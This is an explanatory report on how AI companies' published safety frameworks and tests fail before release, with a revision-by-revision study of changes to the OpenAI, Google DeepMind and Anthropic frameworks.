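# How AI safety rules and harm tests fail between writing and release

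## What the three failures are and how to tell them apart

Companies that build large AI models write rules for themselves about what they may release, which tests a model must pass first, and what a finished system must refuse to do. They publish many of these rules, and in some places the law now requires them to. A published rule can fail at any of several steps before the product reaches users. The developer may withdraw or weaken it (a retired constraint). A test may reveal the harm early enough to act on but have no effect on the release (an unused measurement). Or the rule may officially stay in force while the running system has no means of carrying it out (an unimplemented prohibition). These are working categories, and no established taxonomy of AI safety failures appears to make the same distinctions, though a few come close.

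The three failures are easy to confuse because they can all lead to the same harm, but they need different remedies. For example, a law that makes developers announce every change to their rules does not address a filter that nobody switched on.

### From a written rule to a running system

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Most contain thresholds, which pair a test result or capability level with a consequence that should follow. In version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in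 creating known biological threats, and OpenAI committed not to deploy such a model until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting a deployment. Developers began publishing frameworks voluntarily in 2023, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

A system card, also called a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, giving its test results and safeguards. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change over time, left system cards out of its collection because a card describes one model at one moment, while a framework is standing policy.

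Two other documents deal more with everyday behaviour than with catastrophe. A usage policy tells customers what they may do with a product. The Model Spec, which OpenAI first published in 2024, describes how the company wants its models to behave, including how they should handle conflicting instructions and risky topics. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as both a shared framework for training and evaluation inside the company and a public reference point that outsiders can use to criticise it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, call the document a north star and add that OpenAI is still bringing its systems into closer alignment with it.

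Before a rule in any of these documents can affect a released model, engineers have to turn it into training, instructions to the model, or a filter that inspects requests and answers, and testers have to turn it into prompts with a pass mark. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), for example, scores the models' answers against ten written policies, drawn partly from model providers' own usage policies. Somebody with authority then reads the test results and decides whether to release the model, restrict it, or hold it back. The public gets the model combined with filters, account checks and monitoring, which may differ somewhat from what the testers saw.

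### The criteria

A constraint counts as retired if its text was in force on one date and is weaker or absent on a later one, and if the developer made the change. "Weaker" could mean almost anything, so it helps that Zhu gives a checkable version. A change to a commitment is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or trigger
- who has to act
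- how strongly the wording binds, on a ladder from "must" down to "may"
- how much the developer has to disclose
- what follows from a given result

Zhu also separates removal from relocation, where a commitment survives only in a companion document or in a section of non-binding recommendations. Here, a commitment counts as retired if it moves into recommendations, but not if it moves into a document of equal force. When a revision tightens a commitment in one respect and loosens it in another, Zhu's rule is to code it as weakened. This is consistent but a little harsh on a developer who gave up something small for a larger improvement. Any account of such a case should describe both the tightening and the loosening.

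A constraint can count as retired whether or not the developer announced the change. A material change that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify is a silent change, which is a separate fault.

There also has to have been a constraint in the first place, because deleting a sentence that only permitted a precaution takes away very little. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) distinguishes what developers' policies claim from what they concretely commit to, and criticizes OpenAI's framework for letting the chief executive override safety recommendations.

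A measurement went unused if a result bearing on the specific harm existed before the release, and the release went ahead on the same terms as it would have after a good result. The result can be a test score, an expert review or data from earlier use. The second condition is hard to establish because nobody can observe the release that would have followed a better result. One can instead look for signs that the developer delayed the release, limited its audience, added a filter, left out a feature or ran a second round of testing. If the developer did any of these because of the result, the measurement was used, even if the remedy turned out to be too weak.

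By this criterion, a test result counts as used only if it has an effect, however much attention it received. Executives may have read the bad result, argued about it for a week and concluded, perhaps correctly, that the test was unsound. Any fair account of the case should include their reasons, but the result still changed nothing. Publishing the bad result in a system card doesn't count as using it either, because by then the developer has settled the terms of release.

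An unimplemented prohibition is one whose text was unchanged when the system broke it in ordinary use, meaning in response to plain requests of the kind the product invites. One bad answer proves little, because language models generate text partly by chance and any of them will occasionally break a rule. The evidence has to be a pattern of breaches under plain requests, or direct proof that the relevant filter or check did not exist. The category covers only flat bans. OpenAI presents much of the Model Spec as a target that its models approach by degrees, and missing a target does not in itself break a prohibition.

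Three related problems don't count as any of these failures. The first is harm that nobody measured, whether by test, review or usage data, because there is no record to check. Such harm may still be common. Failures of evaluation make up only 10% of cases in the incident collection behind *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), but the paper gives a good reason to think this is a substantial undercount: a test that misses something seldom produces an incident report. The second is a safeguard that a determined attacker defeats. Enough effort will probably defeat any safeguard now in use, so counting these cases would make every prohibition unimplemented. The third is a rule that a developer replaces with an equally strong one, because this edits the rule rather than retiring it.

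### What to check, and in what order

The text comes first, because the later checks compare things with the rule it states. This requires dated copies of every version, preferably held by somebody other than the developer. Version numbers are not enough, because the text can change while the number stays the same. Zhu found nine files that providers had replaced with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label, without a new identifier, so two readers could hold different documents with the same name. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, new versions of the Model Spec go into a public repository, but the company does not write a blog post for each, so a reader who wants to know what changed has to compare the versions.

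The checker next looks for test results in the system card, reports by outside testers, and any internal documents made public through courts or former staff. The checker compares the date the results existed with the date of release. A card published on release day shows that the results existed by then, whereas a review the developer wrote after an incident may rest on tests that nobody had run before release. The checker also needs the terms of release, including who got access, to which features, and with which safeguards.

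The last thing to check is the running system. This check needs dated exchanges from ordinary accounts, ideally with the same requests repeated over months. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that tracks what models from OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek refuse to write about across more than 400 social issues, and reports that the tool can detect policy changes the companies never announced. A system that seems to ignore its rule may therefore be following a new one that nobody outside the company has read, in which case the checker may need to return to the first check.

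Outsiders can do the first check from public files and the third with patience. The second depends on what developers disclose, by choice or because others force them to, so any public list will probably include too few cases of unused measurements.

### An invented example

Suppose a company runs a health chatbot. Its March policy forbids the chatbot from telling anyone under 18 what dose of a drug to take, and permits release only if the chatbot breaks this rule in at most 2% of tests. In June, testers run 500 conversations in which the user says they are 15 and asks for a dose. The testers count 30 failures (6%), while the limit allows 10.

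Bad luck doesn't explain that result, because a chatbot with a true failure rate of exactly 2% would fail thirty or more times in 500 conversations less than once in a million tests. Three failures in 50 conversations would be the same percentage, but the 2% chatbot would do at least that badly about 8% of the time. The company could then fairly reply that the test was too small to be conclusive, though that would be a reason to run more tests rather than to release the product.

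The company releases the chatbot in July. Every month, 50,000 minors ask it for a dose and 3,000 of them get one. The March limit would have allowed 1,000. At least three sequences of events could have led to that result.

| | Retired constraint | Unused measurement | Unimplemented prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the March policy | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Limit in force at release | 8% | 2% | 2% |
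| June test | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Company's response to the test | None | None | Adds an age filter; second test gives 1% |
| Failure rate in public use | 6% | 6% | 6% |

In the retired-constraint history, the company raised its limit to 8% in May. The release then complied with the policy, so somebody who reads only the July policy and the June result will see a pass. The evidence of the change is the March copy. If the company had instead raised the limit in late June, after seeing the 6% result, it would have committed two of the failures at once, because the result would have been bad under the rule in force when the testers obtained it, and the company would have released despite it. The earlier rule should still apply to that result, because otherwise a company could turn a bad result into a good one by raising the limit afterwards.

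In the unused-measurement case, anyone who has both papers can see the contradiction. The first sets a limit of 2% and the second reports a result of 6%, yet the July release went ahead with the planned features and audience. Outsiders may never get the second paper.

The last history differs from the others because the company did nearly everything right. It took the 6% seriously, built a filter that recognises a stated age, tested again and got 1%. But its engineers connected the filter only to the test version, not to the public app. The policy is intact and the test result is excellent, so the failure is visible only in conversations with the public app, where anyone can find it by saying "I'm 15" and making the request.

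A teenager who gets an AI to state a dose through an hour of elaborate role-play has defeated a safeguard, so the case is excluded. The case is harder to classify if the teenager simply claims to be 30. Teenagers do this all the time, which makes it ordinary use, but the company may never have promised to catch it, so the classification would depend on how the ban is worded.

### Safety as a control loop

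Safety engineers worked on a general version of this problem long before chatbots. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson argued that her profession relied too heavily on explaining accidents as chains of broken parts. One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all controls as they were. One day, catalyst had just entered the reactor and the computer was starting to increase the flow of cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the water at a trickle. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. Every component had worked as specified, but the design didn't require water to flow whenever catalyst did.

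Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person, a management team or a piece of software, has a constraint to uphold. It acts on a process, receives feedback about the state of that process, and uses the feedback to update its model and guide its next action. Drawing on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, Leveson gives four conditions for control: a goal, the ability to affect the system, a model of the system, and a way to find out what state it is in. An accident means that some part of this loop did not adequately enforce a constraint.

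Releasing an AI model fits the scheme fairly well. The people who decide on releases are the controller, and the model and its surrounding product are the process. Tests and usage data are feedback. Holding a model back, restricting it and filtering it are control actions.

Retiring a constraint changes the goal. The rest of the loop may then run perfectly, in the service of something weaker.

An unused measurement is feedback that arrives but leads to no adequate action. Leveson interprets part of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. Earlier flights had produced data on eroded O-ring seals, and engineers had raised concerns about how the seals behaved in the cold. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) gives a clearer example from the Texas City oil refinery, where company audits identified serious risks before the explosion but led to no intervention.

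An unimplemented prohibition is a break between the command and the process. Leveson describes accidents in which operators ordered a valve to open and received a signal that it had opened when it had not, because the designers had wired the signal to indicate only that power had reached the valve. A published prohibition is about as weak as evidence, since it shows only that somebody gave the order. Inspectors can also mistake a written procedure for one in use. According to Leveson, before the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, Dutch regulators checked at their annual inspections that companies had the right documented procedures, but made only a few spot checks on whether anyone used them.

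The three failures do not match Leveson's classification exactly, because it has a separate heading for missing feedback, which corresponds to the unmeasured harms excluded above. More seriously, Leveson distrusts assigning an accident to one cause. In the 1995 crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer where he needed "ROZO", and the aircraft turned toward mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of that slip, from crew procedure to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases, and each would be a complete explanation by itself. A release may likewise fail on more than one of the text, the results and the running system, so a checker should go through all three in every case, even after finding a retired constraint.

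*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to systems that contain AI. It includes missing safety constraints among the routes to an accident, but these are rules that regulators and standards bodies were too slow or too divided to write. A retired constraint is different because somebody did write it. The paper also limits its detailed analysis to systems already in operation and sets aside the layers of management and regulation above them, where release decisions are made. Using the loop to describe those decisions relies on Leveson's broader version rather than theirs.

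### Other ways of dividing the field

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, sort hidden failures into five layers, from whether a system represents evidence honestly to whether AI degrades the wider information environment. Most failures of developers' rules would fall into one layer, which covers whether institutions can still audit and intervene. The categories in *Ghost in the Context* (2026) are closer to the three failures described here. They are directives that disappear, directives that survive in a weakened form, and directives that stay visible but apply to the wrong object. But these directives are instructions in an AI agent's working context, and software can lose them while processing the agent's history, without the developer deciding to drop them.

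The classification closest to this one comes from The Midas Project, a nonprofit that logs changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* divides the group's findings into cases where companies evaded their rules, ignored them or changed them. The examples of evasion are OpenAI, which argued that one of its framework's requirements did not apply to a new coding model, and Google, which answered questions about an updated model by pointing to tests of an older one. The example of ignoring the rules is xAI, which released a model that exceeded the company's own published threshold. The example of changing them is Anthropic, which dropped a commitment to pause development.

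Changing the rules is the same thing as retiring a constraint. The line between evading and ignoring is less clear. xAI also argued that its threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, and Gallagher classes much the same kind of argument from OpenAI as evasion. Separating the two requires judging how good the company's excuse was. The criteria above depend only on whether a relevant result existed before release and whether it altered the terms, so they can be applied to both companies in the same way, with the excuses reported separately.

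This report's scheme has no name for reinterpreting a rule until it no longer applies, but Gallagher's does. If a developer reads its rule so narrowly that it never runs the test, there may be no measurement to call unused. Gallagher's categories, however, describe what companies do with their frameworks, so they don't cover a company that leaves its ban unchanged, breaks no testing promise, and ships a product that does the banned thing on request.

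## How twelve developers revised their safety frameworks

Retired constraints are usually easier to document than the other two failures, because the old and new rules are both public and can be compared. Until 2026, though, researchers mostly scored safety frameworks as they stood on a single date. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification, and noted that without change logs, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a retreat.

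*Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) quantifies that complaint by measuring how much of what changed in a developer's framework a reader could learn from the developer's own account of the revision.

### How Zhu compared the versions

Anthropic published the first of the twelve developers' frameworks in September 2023, and most of the others followed after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Zhu collected 43 files covering every public version, along with nine companion documents and whatever each developer had published to explain its revisions. Five of the twelve (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia) had never issued a second labelled version, so the findings concern the other seven, which had made nineteen revisions between them. Anthropic published redlines, marked-up copies showing every insertion and deletion, for five of these revisions. Six others came with an itemised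 changelog and four with a prose explanation, typically a blog post. Zhu found no published account of xAI's four revisions.

Zhu traced twelve of the nineteen revisions commitment by commitment. The twelve exclude redlined revisions, because a redline shows every change, so none can be silent. A commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself, at any strength from "must" down to "may". A plain description of practice, such as "we test each model", counts as binding at full strength. Zhu looked for each old commitment in the new version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Zhu then searched the new version for commitments with no counterpart in the old one. This produced 710 entries.

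A change is material if it alters at least one of the six features listed in the previous section, such as a commitment's scope or its trigger. Some of the more detailed rules come from legal drafting. If a developer promises to test for several dangers, "including" a named one, and later drops that name, the change is material because the developer had committed to testing for everything on the list. If the name followed "for example" instead, dropping it is normally not material, because the rule it illustrated still stands.

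### Two rates of silence

Zhu classed each material change as announced if someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta announced a large change in its 2026 framework. The rule for a model that reaches the "high" risk threshold went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and Meta stated exactly that in its changelog.

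A change is partly announced if the account names its subject but leaves out its direction or substance. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve, and now promises to do so every twelve months. Its changelog entry reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A change is silent if the account doesn't mention it even that vaguely.

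This gives two rates, depending on how one treats the vague entries:

Strict silent revision rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes

Lenient silent revision rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI has revised its framework once, replacing the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Zhu traced 41 commitments from the Beta and found 42 material changes. OpenAI had weakened, removed or relocated 30 commitments, strengthened 2 and added 10. It announced 18 of the changes, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The strict rate counts the partly announced changes as unannounced, which gives (14 + 10) ÷ 42, or 57%. The lenient rate counts only the 10 that were not announced at all, which gives 10 ÷ 42, or 24%.

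OpenAI's 57% is the lowest strict rate of any developer in the study. Microsoft's, at 86%, is the highest.

### What the counts show

Eight of the twelve traced revisions came with an account, and they contain 392 material changes.

| Type of change | Number | Silent, strict reading | Silent, lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 187 | 130 (70%) | 61 (33%) |
| Strengthened | 54 | 28 (52%) | 16 (30%) |
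| Newly added | 151 | 94 (62%) | 41 (27%) |
| All | 392 | 252 (64%) | 118 (30%) |

These rates depend partly on how finely one divides the text. If a developer rewrites one paragraph containing three commitments and mentions none of them, that counts as three silent changes. Zhu therefore also counted by section, treating a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%, so even on this generous count a reader would miss the substance of about half the changes.

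Longer explanations did not do much to reduce silent changes. Anthropic published over 14,000 words of explanation with version 3.0 of its policy, and 58 of the 86 material changes were still silent on the strict reading. Developers that listed more separate items tended to leave less unmentioned, though a correlation across eight revisions is weak evidence. An Anthropic revision with both a redline and prose accounts is better evidence. The redline marked all five material changes, but a reader of the prose alone would have missed two.

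To assess the direction of change, Zhu used all twelve revisions, including xAI's. They contain 306 material changes to existing commitments, and in 230 of those (75%) the developer weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Mixed changes count as weakened, but the share is still 70% without them. It stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is excluded.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them from Meta, so it doesn't by itself show that frameworks are getting weaker overall. Counting every addition as a strengthening lowers the share of weakenings to 48%, though this is generous because a new clause might only describe what a company "may" do. It is safer to conclude that developers mostly weakened the existing commitments they changed, while also adding many new ones.

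### How far to trust the coding

A Claude model coded all 710 entries in the first pass, and Zhu individually reviewed 244 of them and spot-checked 45 of the rest. The same model then coded every entry three more times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 entries where any of those runs disagreed with the earlier decision. Zhu was the only human coder, and also wrote the coding rules and held the hypothesis. Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study.

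Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. They agreed with Zhu almost perfectly on whether a change was material. Agreement on whether the developer had announced the change was 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether an entry was announced or only partly announced.

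The re-examination moved many entries from silent to partly announced, and the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The strict rate, which counts both groups as silent, fell only from 67% to 64%. I would therefore put more weight on the strict rate, although it treats a vague hint as no announcement.

The study also doesn't show whether 64% is unusual. Zhu had no comparable figure for bank policies or airline safety manuals, which may be just as bad.

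### A lost number at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's framework contains a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Version 2.0 set the first level at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, from September 2025, changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" the definitions of its capability levels. Zhu codes the change as partly announced, since a reader would know that the definitions had changed but would be unlikely to guess that one no longer included the 2x figure.

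Version 3.0 dropped the dated baseline along with "2x", so an evaluator no longer knows which years to compare with. Google DeepMind could fairly say that "2x" was only an example, and Zhu's rules usually don't count a dropped example as material. The new text also cut "can or" from the phrase "can or has been used to accelerate AI development". Under version 2.0 a model reached the level if it was capable of speeding up research that much, but version 3.0, read literally, requires that somebody has already used it to do so, which makes the warning late.

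Unusually, the company's next revision, version 3.1, strengthened more existing commitments (10) than it weakened (6). It also had the lowest strict rate of the eight, at 48%. But all six weakenings were silent on the strict reading, as were all seventeen in version 3.0.

### What OpenAI announced and what it did not

OpenAI promised in the Beta to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models so that outsiders could test them more deeply. Version 2 omits that sentence. Under the closest clause in version 2, OpenAI will work with third parties to evaluate a model if it decides that the release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". None of the twelve changelog items mentions this difference, so it is both a retired constraint and a silent change under this report's criteria.

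The Beta called for qualified independent parties to audit OpenAI's risk evaluations at intervals set by its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. Version 2 leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and the changelog omits this change too. Under a footnote that is also missing from the changelog, models derived from one below the "High" level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly.

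OpenAI was open about its most controversial change, which concerned persuasion. The beta version of its framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. A model reached "medium" if its writing was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and "high" if it matched a "country-wide change agent" who could sway elections. OpenAI could not deploy a model that remained at "high" after safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium", one level below the ban.

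Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework removed the persuasion category. OpenAI wrote in the text that the framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion does not meet its criteria. It also wrote that many persuasion risks need solutions at the level of society, and that it would continue to study how persuasive its models are. In both the changelog and the accompanying post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI states that it will handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

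The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning unpersuasive and pointed to the Beta's top level, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI had called such a model "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states" in the Beta. It is hard to see how such a weapon could fall short of severe harm, unless OpenAI had come to doubt that a model could ever be so persuasive, which would be a respectable reason but not the one it gave.

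The move also put the subject in a document with less force. The Model Spec can tell a model not to manipulate people's politics, but it does not stop OpenAI from releasing a model that scores too high. About a year after the move, in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices align with new legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework includes a risk tier for harmful manipulation.

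The other disputed change was a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what happened, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 added a similar but looser provision, which allows risk relative to competitors to inform deployment decisions.

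Zhu counts OpenAI's clause as announced, which seems right, but mainly because of the blog post. In the changelog item, OpenAI promises an approach for "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another company releases such a system. Anyone who read only that line might well think OpenAI had made a stricter promise.

### Why weakenings are quieter

Zhu tests two explanations from the sociology of organisations. One is structural secrecy, an idea Diane Vaughan developed in her 1996 study of the Challenger disaster. In a large organisation, specialists each see their own part of the work, and nobody sees how the small deviations add up. If this happens with a safety framework, the people who write its changelog record the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments that changed along the way. The changelog would then have gaps, but there is no reason to expect it to omit bad news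 more often than good.

The rival idea, decoupling, comes from John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), who argued that organisations often maintain a formal structure for outsiders to see and keep it separate from what they actually do. A company like that would describe the rules it adds and say less about those it loosens. On the strict reading, Zhu finds this pattern, with 70% of weakenings silent compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings are silent more often in seven of the eight revisions, although some of those comparisons involve very few changes. OpenAI's, for example, includes only two strengthenings.

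The table above gives reasons for caution. On the lenient reading, the gap almost vanishes (33% against 30%), so developers seem to mention weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but are less likely to state the direction of the change when it is a weakening. They typically use words such as "sharpened" and "adjusting", which is a milder kind of decoupling than omitting the change. The difference also depends on the distinction between announced and partly announced changes, where the coders agreed least. Developers also failed to announce 62% of their new commitments, which is odd for companies trying to show off their rules.

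On balance, the evidence favours decoupling as an explanation of the direction, while structural secrecy probably explains much of the general vagueness. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, and the evidence doesn't establish one, since the people who write a changelog may emphasise the new parts simply because they are proud of them.

A weaker text doesn't necessarily mean weaker practice. Stelling and colleagues list as a limitation of their study that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do. OpenAI may give outside testers as much access as before without promising it. Practice can also become stricter before the text does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and safety reviews between stages of development, all introduced well after version 2. But when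 a company retires a constraint, outsiders lose the ability to hold the company to the practice.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though what would count as a violation remains unclear. A company that loosens its framework therefore also loosens the rules it can be fined for breaking.

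The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further. According to Zhu, signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining what changed and why.

Neither rule requires a developer to list each change. A company can justify a revision at length, or describe it theme by theme, without readers being able to tell which commitments changed. Among the eight traced revisions that came with an account, the five from after SB 53 took effect have a strict rate of 67%, compared with 60% for the three from before. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, but there is no sign yet that it helped.

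Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would satisfy the duty, and Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions, so the duty cannot be very burdensome. But in the redlined revision that Zhu traced, Anthropic nowhere stated the direction of two of the five changes, and a company could bury an important deletion among dozens of trivial edits. Readers also need the old text. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has an itemised changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from its hosting site, so nobody outside the company can check the list.

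OpenAI's next revision will be a good test of its present rules. In version 2 of its framework, the company committed to halting further development of a model at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI said that an upcoming system called Astra may have reached that level in cybersecurity and that the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

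## Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. The promise was the core of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the framework that scored highest in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues. In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced it with a narrower promise that depends on what its competitors do. Anthropic has defended the change at length, arguing in part that the old rule made safety testing less honest.

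### The original promise

Each threshold in the policy required a matching set of safeguards, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3, for example, includes filters that block dangerous requests and answers, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. It also includes protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined and hoped to define them once it knew more.

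In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures. The summary in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

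Version 2 included an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, the same capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic's own model would then add little to the danger. If it used the exception, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

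### Nine versions in three years

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists nine versions up to July 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Longer interval between tests; new threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; end of the promise to define each level's tests in advance |
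| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the general commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic may still pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
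| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised threshold for automated AI research; fewer staff guaranteed the full risk reports |

Anthropic had loosened some requirements at awkward moments well before version 3.0. In 2024, its review of its first year under the policy found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy changes that the longer interval avoids rushed, lower-quality testing. That may well be true, and a three-day delay is trivial, but Anthropic still extended a deadline after missing it.

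The changes in spring 2025 drew more criticism because Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. In March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. According to the changelog, it did so because capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, and it preferred to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The web page's note on the revision mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced.

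On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision and argued that the biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the filters on almost any question, than through theft, and that very few employees could steal a model anyway. For models that automate AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage from inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

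The argument is reasonable but incomplete, since a thief could also give many people an unguarded model by posting one stolen copy online. Critics mainly objected that Anthropic had relaxed a standard days before having to meet it. The change narrowed a commitment, so it counts as a small retired constraint, but Anthropic did announce it.

### What version 3.0 requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the old policy's ambition is now in the industry recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

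The difference is clearest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most capable states could not steal or use it to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably require the fourth level on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on security. Under the old rule, a company would have had to wait until its security was adequate.

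Some unconditional promises remain. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. It will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. If the reasoning depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

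Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Version 3.0 defines this as a model that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. As a working test, Anthropic asks whether the model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has built such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
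- **Everyone else is safe.** It has strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make that strong argument. It must then delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs.

In a third situation, one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up in that case, but not necessarily to delay.

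Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all build highly capable models within the same few months, and one of the rivals has poor safeguards. The first condition fails because Anthropic has no lead, and the second fails because of the rival's poor safeguards. Anthropic would then have no duty to wait, however weak its own safeguards were. This is probably the most likely way for such models to arrive, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

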